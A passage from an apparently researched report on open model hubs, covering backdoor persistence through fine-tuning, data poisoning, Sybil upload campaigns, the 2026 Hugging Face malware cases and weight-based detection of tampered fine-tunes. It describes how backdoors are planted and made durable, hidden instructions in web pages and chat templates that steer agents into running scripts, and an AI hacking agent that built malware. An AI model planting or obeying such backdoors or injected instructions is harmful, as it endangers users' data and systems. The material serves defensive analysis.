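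| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Averaging reduces noise less when the models are similar. With 100 models and a correlation of ρ = 0.391, it cuts the noise only to 63% of one model's, compared with 10% if the models were independent.

In Kohli's experiment, too, the majority vote of nine models was barely more accurate than the best single model, at 72.0% versus 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

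Differences in question difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed, explain little of the correlation between models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Questions that are hard for language models but easy for people could still explain more. Ambiguous labels could also contribute, because a model with a defensible minority reading counts as wrong. But the effective number of independent models was no higher, at 1.99, on RewardBench, where models choose the better of two responses and the correct answers are fixed in advance.

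Models from different developers were only slightly less correlated than models from the same developer, with an average correlation of about 0.39 compared with 0.44. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell to 1.93. This was mostly because the seven remaining models had a higher average correlation, rather than because there were two fewer models. That fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models tend to share errors.

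Human labellers were more independent than the models on the same questions. Kohli estimated an effective number of 5.8 for panels of ten people, and between 4 and 5 on two similar sets of questions where the nine models scored 2.3 to 2.5. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the majority human label defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make isn't counted as a mistake.

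The figure of 2.2 depends on the tasks and models Kohli tested. All the tasks involved choosing from a few fixed answers, and correlations could differ for tasks such as writing code. Newer models have also replaced most of the nine. The formula treats every pair as equally correlated, but a second method that drops this assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16.

Neither experiment measured the correlation among many fine-tunes of one checkpoint, which is the most relevant case for a hub and probably has a higher correlation. Suppose that on the invented hub the correlation is 0.8 between fine-tunes of the same base and 0.39 between fine-tunes of different bases. With 60, 25 and 15 descendants of the three bases, 44% of pairs share a base, and the average correlation is 0.57. The 100 fine-tunes then have an effective number of about 1.7, the same as three models, one from each base.

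### Shared errors and shared tampering

Correlation in ordinary errors doesn't measure the chance that the same person tampered with two models. Claude and Gemini often made the same mistakes in Kohli's test, but nobody could put a backdoor in both by altering a single file. Conversely, two fine-tunes of a tampered base might make quite different ordinary errors, because their publishers trained them for different tasks, and still share a backdoor if it survived the fine-tuning.

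The formula can still describe tampering if ρ refers to whether two models are tampered with instead of whether they make the same errors. This use of it is an inference and does not come from Kohli. On the invented hub, suppose each of the three bases has the same small, independent chance of containing a backdoor, and that a backdoor in a base always reaches every descendant. Then ρ is 1 for two models with the same base and 0 for two with different bases. The average is 0.44, and the effective number of the 100 fine-tunes is 2.25. Squaring each family's share gives the same answer more directly:

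1 / (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²) ≈ 2.25

Two randomly chosen declared fine-tunes in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot have the same direct parent 0.66% of the time. If tampering struck each parent independently and always reached its children, the 191,072 fine-tunes would be equivalent to about 152 independent models. That is far above the ceiling of 2.6 that Kohli's correlation implies for ordinary errors.

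The number of models that are independent with respect to tampering could be well below 152, because many of the parents themselves share a base or a developer. Someone could also, in principle, affect models with no common ancestor by planting harmful text on websites that several developers use for training data, and a family tree would not show that connection.

Models from a single family count as only one independent model with respect to tampering in their shared base, however many of them an auditor collects.

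## What happens to the majority when a shared base model is tampered with?

A backdoor in a base checkpoint threatens the majority only if it survives what people do to the base afterwards. Fine-tuning is the main test because it changes the weights that hold the backdoor. In experiments, fine-tuning on clean data has left some backdoors fully intact and cut the attack success rate of others from 100% to below 10%. The outcome depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor and how the later developer trained the model.

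### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Someone who fine-tunes a model to answer medical questions will almost never have examples that contain the attacker's trigger, so the training does not penalise the hidden behaviour. According to *Fine-Pruning* (2018), clean data does not activate the neurons that encode a backdoor, so their gradients are close to zero and training barely changes them. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning tends to stay in a region of weights where the backdoor still works, because it lowers only the error on clean data.

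Clean training can still weaken a backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one training step as

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η · (g_b · g_c)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's output. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and g_c is the gradient of the error on clean data. If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is zero and the step does not affect the backdoor. If the product is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. The product was negative for the ordinary backdoors that Zhan and colleagues planted in three language models, so clean training tended to weaken them even without any triggers in the data. The formula describes a single step, and the gradients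 can change over thousands of steps.

The backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues compared backdoors with roughly the same gradient product and found that, after fine-tuning, the initially weakest had an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%.

### How much survives

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools or websites. The backdoor made an agent send private information to an outside server. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. For the customer-service agents, they used up to 5,000 examples of airline bookings and general tool use, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. For the web agents, they used a clean version of the originally poisoned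 dataset, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful outcomes, did not stop the attack either. In another test by the same researchers, it raised the share of tasks completed from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate stayed above 99%. An agent could leak the data and still finish its task, so the reward did not discourage the leak.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that only partly survived later fine-tuning. Triggered by the length of the input, it made the model reveal its system prompt, the developer's private instructions. They planted it using a coding dataset and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate, which had been close to 100% for inputs comfortably over the length limit, fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly,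 compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors eroded much more in coding agents. The trigger was a code comment, and the hidden action was to upload a file of passwords and keys. All three models started with an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers fine-tuned them on 5,000 clean records of agents solving programming tasks, then applied reinforcement learning. They repeated the test with backdoors trained in advance to withstand clean fine-tuning.

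| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The figures depend heavily on the setup. With an earlier data split, the ordinary backdoor kept 49% in the smallest model and 40% in the middle one. Planting the backdoor also damaged the largest model, which went from solving 101 of 300 programming tasks to 20. Few developers would probably build on a base model that performed so badly.

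Training intensity may explain part of the gap between these results and those of Boisvert and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues made 3,000 weight updates, while the customer-service agents received about 310 at most, at one-fiftieth of the learning rate. However, the web agents' backdoor survived intact even though their learning rate was at least ten times that of the customer-service agents.

A low attack success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. At 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 64%.

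Some tampering survives in a form that the attack success rate doesn't measure. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to classify any film review containing the word "Trump" as negative. They then kept its weights fixed and trained only a new final layer, which sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. When an entry began with the trigger word, the model labelled it "animal" 99.88% of the time. The attack success rate misses this effect because the new task had no "negative" label for the attacker to target, even though the trigger made the model useless on those entries.

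### What weakens a backdoor, and what preserves it

Training on varied data seems to remove a backdoor better than repeating the same data. Zhan and colleagues continued training their 7-billion-parameter model on the same 5,000 records, and 3,100 more updates only lowered the attack success rate from 20% to 17%. After a similar number of updates on new records, the rate fell to 2%. The new records came from failed attempts at tasks, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reported a similar pattern in an older kind of language model. Fine-tuning on 512,000 different examples neutralised the backdoor, but after 25 passes through one dataset the model largely retained its triggers.

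Continued pretraining, which trains a model on additional general text, also weakens backdoors slowly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that how quickly they weakened depended on how the attacker had mixed poisoned and clean data, even among backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first. Testing the base model before fine-tuning therefore can't show how long a backdoor will last.

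*Fine-Pruning* deleted neurons that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tuned the rest. Neither step fully removed the backdoor alone, but the combination was effective. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* instead recommends moving the weights further from their starting point. Both approaches require the developer to take steps that ordinary fine-tuning does not include.

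An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later clean training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in three small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Clean training on the same task reduced the success rate of a simple backdoor from 100% to 70% in one model, from 87% to 4% in another, and from 46% to zero in the third. The success rate of a backdoor designed to last stayed at 100% in all three.

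The same researchers found that efforts to preserve a model's old skills can also preserve a backdoor. When they trained one of the models on mathematics and programming, the durable backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task also fell. When they mixed in clean examples of the original task to prevent forgetting, accuracy recovered and the backdoor's success rate returned to 100%. Many people who fine-tune a model want to keep its general abilities, so they have good reason to train gently or include such examples.

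### Independent and inherited tampering

On the invented hub, 60 of the 100 fine-tunes descend from base A, 25 from base B and 15 from base C. Suppose each fine-tune has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the others. The chance that at least 51 are bad is then

Σ (from k = 51 to 100) C(100, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 4 × 10⁻³⁹

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of 100.

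Suppose each base has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, and every descendant inherits its base's backdoor. Base A's 60 descendants form a majority by themselves, while the other two bases have only 40 between them. Backdoored models are therefore a majority exactly when base A is backdoored, which has a probability of 5%.

The expected number of bad models is five in both cases. If tampering is independent, the hub will almost certainly have a few bad models, and the chance of none is 0.6%. If tampering is inherited, there is an 86% chance that every model is clean, but a 5% chance that at least 60 are bad. A spot check that finds no backdoors is therefore weak evidence that a majority will be safe from inherited tampering.

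The sizes of the families matter as well as their number. If the three bases had 40, 35 and 25 descendants, a bad majority would require at least two bad bases, and its probability would fall to about 0.7%. These calculations are only illustrative, because the 5% figure is invented and there are no reliable statistics for estimating the real one.

Fine-tuning may remove the backdoor from some descendants. Suppose base A is the only bad base and each of its 60 descendants keeps the backdoor independently with probability s. The expected number of bad models is then 60s, which reaches 51 when s is 0.85.

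| Survival rate s | Average number of bad models | Chance of at least 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 100% |
| 90% | 54 | 93% |
| 85% | 51 | 59% |
| 80% | 48 | 21% |
| 74% | 44 | 3% |
| 40% | 24 | about one in a trillion |

Bases A and B have 85 descendants between them, so if both bases were bad, a survival rate of 60% would be enough to produce 51 bad models on average.

The attack success rates from the experiments measure how often a backdoor works in one fine-tuned model, so they do not translate directly into s. If all 60 descendants of base A had a backdoor that worked 40% of the time, all 60 would still be tampered with, and the hub would have lost its honest majority.

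The table can, however, describe the models' answers to a single triggered prompt if s is the attack success rate and the backdoor succeeds or fails independently in each descendant. At the rates above 90% that Boisvert and colleagues found, most of the 100 answers would usually be bad. At the 74% that Zhan and colleagues' prepared backdoor achieved, most answers would be bad on only 3% of triggered prompts.

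Independence is doubtful here because descendants of one base model may well respond to the same prompts in the same way. In the extreme case where the backdoor always succeeds or fails in all 60 together, a 74% success rate would produce a bad majority on 74% of triggered prompts. The true figure for such a family could be anywhere between 3% and 74%, and none of these experiments measured it.

### A malicious developer, an altered copy or poisoned data

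A shared base model can be compromised in at least three ways, which differ in how many descendants they affect and how well the evidence supports them. Several of the experiments used well-known open models, but the researchers planted the backdoors in their own copies, so the results do not suggest that the published originals contain any.

A malicious developer could put a backdoor in a base model before releasing it, which would expose every descendant. This attacker controls the whole training process and can prepare the backdoor for later fine-tuning. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, demonstrated such preparation on an image classifier. The attack worked on fewer than 1% of triggered images before fine-tuning, and on more than 99% after someone fine-tuned an adapter on any of five datasets that the attacker had not used. Testing the base before release would have revealed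 almost nothing, even to someone who knew the trigger. In the same experiment, the success rate of one older backdoor fell from 91% to 4.5% after fine-tuning, while another's stayed at 98%. These laboratory results show that a developer could do this, but not whether any developer has.

In a second case, the developer is honest but somebody else publishes an altered copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, in which the company Mithril Security hid an altered language model on Hugging Face. This happened on a real hub, but it was a demonstration, not a criminal attack. Most of the persistence experiments also resemble this case, since the researchers altered a published model.

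An altered copy can affect only the models that people build from it. If 20 of base A's 60 descendants came from the copy, at most 20 of the 100 fine-tunes would be bad and the majority would be safe. The copy would need at least 51 descendants to threaten the majority, which could happen if the copy is more convenient than the original, as repackaged models often are. This case is also the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can compare a supposedly exact copy with the developer's own files, though a quantised copy will differ from them for legitimate reasons.

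The third possibility is that an honest developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data, which someone else may have planted on purpose. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this by training models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program.

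In the largest model tested, which had 4 billion parameters, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The 92.7% figure is compatible with an average success rate per attempt as low as 8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests. Larger models were more vulnerable, and the attack sometimes worked on the largest even when only one part in 200,000 of the training text was poisoned.

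Developers can also end up training on poisoned data when they use one agent to generate examples for another. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages that a data-collecting agent visited, which affected 2.3% of the resulting examples. A model fine-tuned on those examples obeyed the hidden instructions 92% of the time, compared with 41% before.

A large supply of clean data offers less protection than it might seem to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that clean data can even help the attacker. A small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to create a backdoor alone, but created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples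 helped the model identify the trigger as the feature that mattered. A developer who inspects training examples one at a time could therefore underestimate their combined effect.

Poisoned web text could also reach all three base models on the invented hub. The earlier calculation treated them as independent and put the chance that all three would be bad at 0.0125%. If they all trained on the same poisoned text, and that text were the only source of each model's 5% chance of picking up the backdoor, the chance that all three are bad could be as high as 5%.

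## What stops one actor from publishing most of the models?

An attacker who can't tamper with a popular base model can instead try to upload enough bad models to outnumber the honest ones. An open hub has little to prevent this. One person can open many accounts, and someone who has made one bad fine-tune can produce slightly different copies with almost no extra work.

### Why counting accounts proves so little

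*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes entities, the people or computers that act, from identities, the names they present to others. An honest entity presents one identity, but a dishonest one may present many. A user who picks five identities so that no single party can cheat her may therefore have picked the same party five times. Theorems that hold when at most f of n participants are dishonest are of little use unless something ties identities to entities.

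Douceur considered three ways to establish that two identities belong to different entities. A trusted authority can certify them, the user can test them herself, or identities she has already accepted can vouch for them.

In a direct test, each identity must do something that one entity could not do several times over, such as solve a hard computational puzzle within a time limit. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest legitimate participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. For example, if the weakest publisher has a laptop, an attacker with a thousand times its computing power gets a thousand identities.

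The tests must also happen simultaneously, because otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another for any number of identities. People join a hub on different days, so simultaneous tests are hardly possible. Douceur noted that a storage test could run indefinitely, with each participant holding a large block of data and occasionally proving that it is still there. But this would tie up most of every participant's storage.

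Vouching has similar problems. If q vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, q bad identities can admit as many others as they like. Even a single attacker with the weakest computer can gain extra identities if honest participants test newcomers at different times. The attacker can show a different identity to each group of q honest participants, and each group will vouch for the one it tested. With 100 honest participants and q = 5, the attacker gets 20 identities. A system that can tolerate up to half of its identities being bad would then tolerate only up to 2.5% bad entities.

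Douceur concluded that no large system can reliably tell entities apart without some central authority. Doing so would require everyone to have nearly equal resources, tests to run simultaneously across the whole system, and each newcomer to be vouched for by more participants than there are bad ones.

### How many uploads make a majority

An actor needs m + 1 bad uploads to outnumber m honest models. If a user compares 20 honest fine-tunes of one base model, 21 bad uploads added to that set would form a majority. Outnumbering every model on Hugging Face would take more than three million uploads, which would be easy to notice, but nobody compares a model with the whole hub.

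On the invented hub, base C has 15 descendants. An attacker who added 16 more would control 52% of that family but only 14% of the resulting 116 models on the hub, so hub-wide statistics would barely reflect the change. An auditor who used the family as a reference population would be comparing suspect models with a group in which just over half the models were the attacker's.

Methods with a lower breakdown point need even fewer bad uploads. If a method fails once a fraction β of its inputs are bad, the attacker needs about

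m · β / (1 − β)

uploads. With 20 honest models, ten uploads are enough to reach one third and seven to exceed one quarter.

### The upload campaigns of 2026

Several attackers published malicious files on Hugging Face in bulk in 2026. They wanted to infect the computers of people who used the files, and no report suggests that any of them was trying to create a majority. Still, their campaigns indicate how many repositories and accounts one actor can run.

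The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious Hugging Face repositories, under seven accounts, disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The most popular one contained no model, only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats. After Hugging Face removed the accounts behind the first wave, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

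The script's repository had 28,412 downloads by late October, but this is not a count of victims, because the script ran only if the user allowed the model to execute its own code.

Another campaign needed little human labour. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how JFrog, also a security company, traced 13 repositories to an AI agent built for hacking. Two were disguised as language models and contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. The other 11 were tests or places to store stolen data. The agent tested the first fake model on its own machine and so published its own keys, which exposed the agent. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims.

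The largest campaign used web pages instead of models. JFrog found fake computer game cheats advertised on 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which normally host AI demonstrations. The pages belonged to 175 accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). Most of these accounts dated from 2025, and the attackers appear to have hijacked some of them, so an account's age is weak evidence of good faith. The pages led to repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. A new repository appeared there about every 30 seconds for 11 hours, a pace at which 21 uploads would take about ten minutes.

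### What a low count of malicious models shows

The most complete search so far found very few malicious models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. The five came from two actors and had 2,428 downloads in total.

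All five files had a malicious chat template, a small program inside the model file that formats the conversation before the model reads it. Two also had a program hidden at the end of the file for controlling Windows computers, and their templates made the model ask the user to run it. In the other three, when the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added an instruction for coding agents to download and run a script. This works much like a backdoor in the weights, except that the weights can be clean.

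The result is good evidence that this type of malware was rare on the hub that day. It provides almost no evidence about backdoors in weights, because Malspark's tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model. The scan also took place two days after Hugging Face disabled the hacking agent's 13 repositories, so it could not count them. None of the campaigns described here involved tampered weights. Attackers may see little reason to tamper with weights while simpler methods work, or tampered models may exist unnoticed.

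The rate can also be low across the hub but high in one part of it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), all five models were advertised as "uncensored", and three came from one account that offered versions of Qwen for cybersecurity work. Someone comparing a few uncensored Qwen models for that purpose could have included all three.

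### Borrowed popularity

An attacker can reach many users with a single upload if it becomes popular enough. In May 2026 a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) concluded that these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the copy, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as a first and last name followed by three digits.

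The game-cheat campaign did the same on GitHub, where its accounts gave each other's repositories about 340,000 stars, or roughly 200 each. Both cases fit Douceur's result about vouching, because likes and stars are a form of vouching and someone who controls enough accounts can produce as many as needed.

Leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or user votes, are harder to manipulate with accounts alone, but attackers can still game them. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 leaderboards. Thirteen let outside developers submit models, and eight of those ranked models on public test data, so an attacker can raise a model's score by training it on that data. Where users vote between two anonymous answers, an attacker who can recognise the malicious model's answers can vote for them.

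An attacker can also start from a model that already ranks well and add a hidden behaviour while preserving most of its abilities. Suri and colleagues tested this with models for text, speech, images and text search, and achieved high rankings with versions that contained backdoors or deliberate biases.

People readily download derivatives from publishers they know little about. In May 2025, derivatives accounted for more than a third of text-generation downloads on Hugging Face. Suri and colleagues found that one individual's quantised copy of Microsoft's Phi 3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads that month, nearly as many as the original's 316,000.

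A high ranking could also lead other developers to fine-tune a backdoored model, spreading its backdoor to more of the hub's models. The attacker may then need to upload only one model, because honest developers would publish the rest of the majority from their own accounts.

### When a cluster makes honest models look odd

Even a colluding minority can distort a comparison. Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz (2025), in *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces*, simulated a market in which buyers pay sellers for gradients that improve a model. Usually three of the ten sellers were malicious. The researchers compared plain averaging with 11 ways of choosing or combining contributions more robustly, using five datasets of images, text and tables.

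The colluding sellers sent contributions that were close to each other and to the centre of the honest ones. Honest sellers' contributions varied more because their data differed. Methods that rejected outliers therefore tended to reject honest sellers and pay the colluders, sometimes without visibly reducing the resulting model's accuracy. Adding random noise to protect privacy made honest sellers look even more suspicious.

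This can turn a minority into a majority. Suppose seven honest sellers send the numbers 2, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16 and 20, and three colluders each send 14. The median of all ten is 13.5. A buyer who rejects the three numbers furthest from the median drops 2, 5 and 20, all from honest sellers. If those sellers give up and the others send the same numbers again, the median is 14 and the two numbers furthest from it are 8 and 10. If the buyer rejects those and their sellers leave too, the colluders are three of the remaining five.

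In the simulation, too, the problem grew over repeated rounds as unpaid honest sellers left. Colluders who didn't know the buyer's rule could learn it by trial and error. After an initial period of little income, about 60% of them were paid each round, and they recovered their costs after about 31 rounds.

A hub has no such payments, and publishers of unusual fine-tunes don't leave when one user's filter rejects their models. But the first step of the argument still applies, because a tight cluster of near-copies can make honest models with varied purposes look like outliers.

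### Discounting models that look alike

One response to near-copies is to give them less weight. FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues introduced for federated learning in 2020, assumes that Sybil identities serve a common goal and therefore send similar updates, while honest participants have different data and send more varied ones. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, describe how it works. The server adds up each participant's updates over time and compares every pair of totals, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

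cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the two totals point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Participants who are too similar to another participant get a low weight.

This assumption is nearly the reverse of the one behind the robust aggregation theorems, which need honest inputs to be close together. On a hub, honest models fine-tuned from the same base can be similar because they start from the same weights, and two people who make medical assistants may also use much of the same training data. FoolsGold was not designed for this setting, so what follows is an inference.

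In a simplified version of the rule, a model's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other model. Suppose five honest siblings have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and one tampered model has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The honest models get a weight of 0.2 each, or 1.0 together, and the tampered model gets 0.9. The tampered model therefore has 47% of the total weight, compared with 17% in a plain average. The full method adjusts the weights further, but it still can't distinguish honest similarity from collusion.

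The size of the problem would depend on whether the user compares complete sets of weights or only each model's differences from the base. Complete sets of weights would look almost identical for all fine-tunes of one base. The differences would vary more, especially between models made for different purposes. But the most useful fine-tunes for checking a medical model are other medical models, and FoolsGold would be most likely to discount those because they are similar.

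Attackers can also avoid the penalty by making their models less alike. Tertulino and colleagues tested FoolsGold in a simulated federation of ten hospitals training a model to predict patient deaths. FoolsGold stopped Sybils that sent similar updates but failed when each Sybil added its own random variation.

### Identity checks and upload costs

Tertulino and colleagues mainly proposed checking participants' identities. An authority, such as a licensing board, gives each real hospital a digital credential, and the system ignores updates from anyone without one. This check rejected every unauthorised update, even when Sybils made up 60% of would-be participants, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack. Without the check, robust aggregators could handle a minority of Sybils, but failed when half the participants were Sybils that had trained on real patient records with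 the outcomes reversed.

The identity check did not stop real hospitals from sending bad updates, but combining it with the coordinate-wise median protected the model against both outside Sybils and one or two dishonest hospitals. Robust aggregation needs a limit on the number of bad participants, and identity checks provide one if the authority running them is honest and hard to deceive.

Hospitals already have licences, but a hub's publishers include students, hobbyists and people who use pseudonyms. Checking everyone's identity would be expensive and would exclude some honest contributors, including people who lack accepted documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. It would make impersonation harder. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reports Hugging Face repositories under names that imitated Facebook, Visa and SpaceX, among others. But attackers could still steal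 verified accounts and use them, as the hijacked accounts in the game-cheat campaign suggest.

Charging for uploads would avoid identity checks, but the price is hard to set. At $5 per upload, a majority over 20 honest models would cost $105. Pluto Security estimated that its attacker earned about $5,000, enough for 1,000 uploads at that price. Making 21 uploads cost $5,000 would require a fee of about $240, which few hobbyists would pay to share a model. An attacker would also pay only for uploads in the group it targets, while the fee would apply to honest publishers in every group. Even at $5, publishers would have paid about $10 million for the two million repositories that Hugging Face gained in the first ten months of 2026.

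A less restrictive option is to let anyone upload but count only one model from each verified publisher in comparisons and votes. Pseudonymous publishers could still share their work, and unverified copies would no longer affect the majority. However, fewer honest models would count. If only six of 20 honest siblings had verified publishers, an attacker would need seven verified identities to outnumber them, instead of 21 unverified ones. Whether that is harder depends on how difficult it is to get each false identity verified.

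Such a rule would also do nothing about tampering inherited from a shared base model, which verified and honest publishers can pass on unknowingly.

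## Can a tampered fine-tune be found by comparing it with its siblings?

A user who can't tell which publishers are honest can still compare a fine-tune with other fine-tunes of the same base. In experiments, such comparisons have found most simple backdoors in small models. However, the researchers compared the suspect models with models they had trained themselves, or with a base they assumed was clean. Siblings downloaded from a hub may also have been tampered with, and a few tampered ones can make each other harder to detect.

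### How the comparison works

Screening by weight difference has four steps:

1. Subtract the base checkpoint's weights from the suspect's. An adapter needs no subtraction, because it already consists of changes to the base.
2. Reduce the weight difference to a statistic, such as its overall size.
3. Calculate the same statistic for a reference population of other fine-tunes of that base, and work out how many standard deviations the suspect is from their average.
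4. Flag the suspect if this score exceeds a threshold.

If x is the suspect's value, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reference values, the score is

z = (x − μ) / s

Suppose five reference fine-tunes have the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is about 1.4. A suspect with a value of 15 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so an auditor with a threshold of 3 would flag it.

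The overall size of the weight change is a poor statistic for finding tampering, because an honest publisher who trains at a higher learning rate also changes the weights more. Better statistics describe the structure of the change, such as whether a few directions dominate it or which words it affects.

### Experiments on full fine-tunes

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, developed a statistic that can reveal part of the trigger. A fine-tune that learned to react to a particular word must have changed how its weights respond to that word. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, the method therefore calculates

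‖ΔW · xₖ‖

where ΔW is the weight difference and xₖ is the base model's internal representation of token k. A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed the response to that token. The auditor never has to run the suspect model.

The raw values are nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of one base tend to amplify the same tokens. The values from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardised each token's value against its mean and standard deviation across clean fine-tunes. In a test on three backdoors, the standardised values identified the trigger every time and the raw values never did.

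The final method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". Khilar had fixed the statistic before choosing these triggers, so it wasn't tuned to them. But all the models did the same simple task, answering questions about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts.

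In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a language model as the auditor. A script lists the tokens that the weight difference affects most and shows how often clean fine-tunes have the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads this one-page list and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The main backdoor made a small coding model, based on Google's Gemma 3 270M, send web requests to the wrong address. On one page, a row showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test" at the end of an address. None of 22 clean fine-tunes had this effect.

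GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. A simple rule-based script given the same pages also flagged 40 backdoored fine-tunes, but it flagged 26 clean ones. In a smaller test on a one-billion-parameter model, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. It did worse on tampering that the pages were not designed to show, flagging 6 of 15 fine-tunes that sent an additional web request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address.

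An earlier pilot study by Bulut suggests that comparison with a clean sibling can make a backdoored fine-tune much easier to detect. Given pairs of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, a language model picked out the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17.

### Experiments on adapters

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) screened adapters for tampering without error. They calculated five statistics for each of four weight matrices in one layer, then fitted a classifier to the resulting 20 numbers. For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with two to three billion parameters), they fitted the classifier on 400 clean and 100 tampered adapters and tested it on 50 of each. Overall size was the least informative statistic in all three families.

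The test was fairly easy, because the new tampered adapters used the same two triggers as those in the calibration set. An auditor would rarely have 100 adapters known to be tampered with. A detector that wrongly flags almost 6% of clean adapters would also still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a sample of 50.

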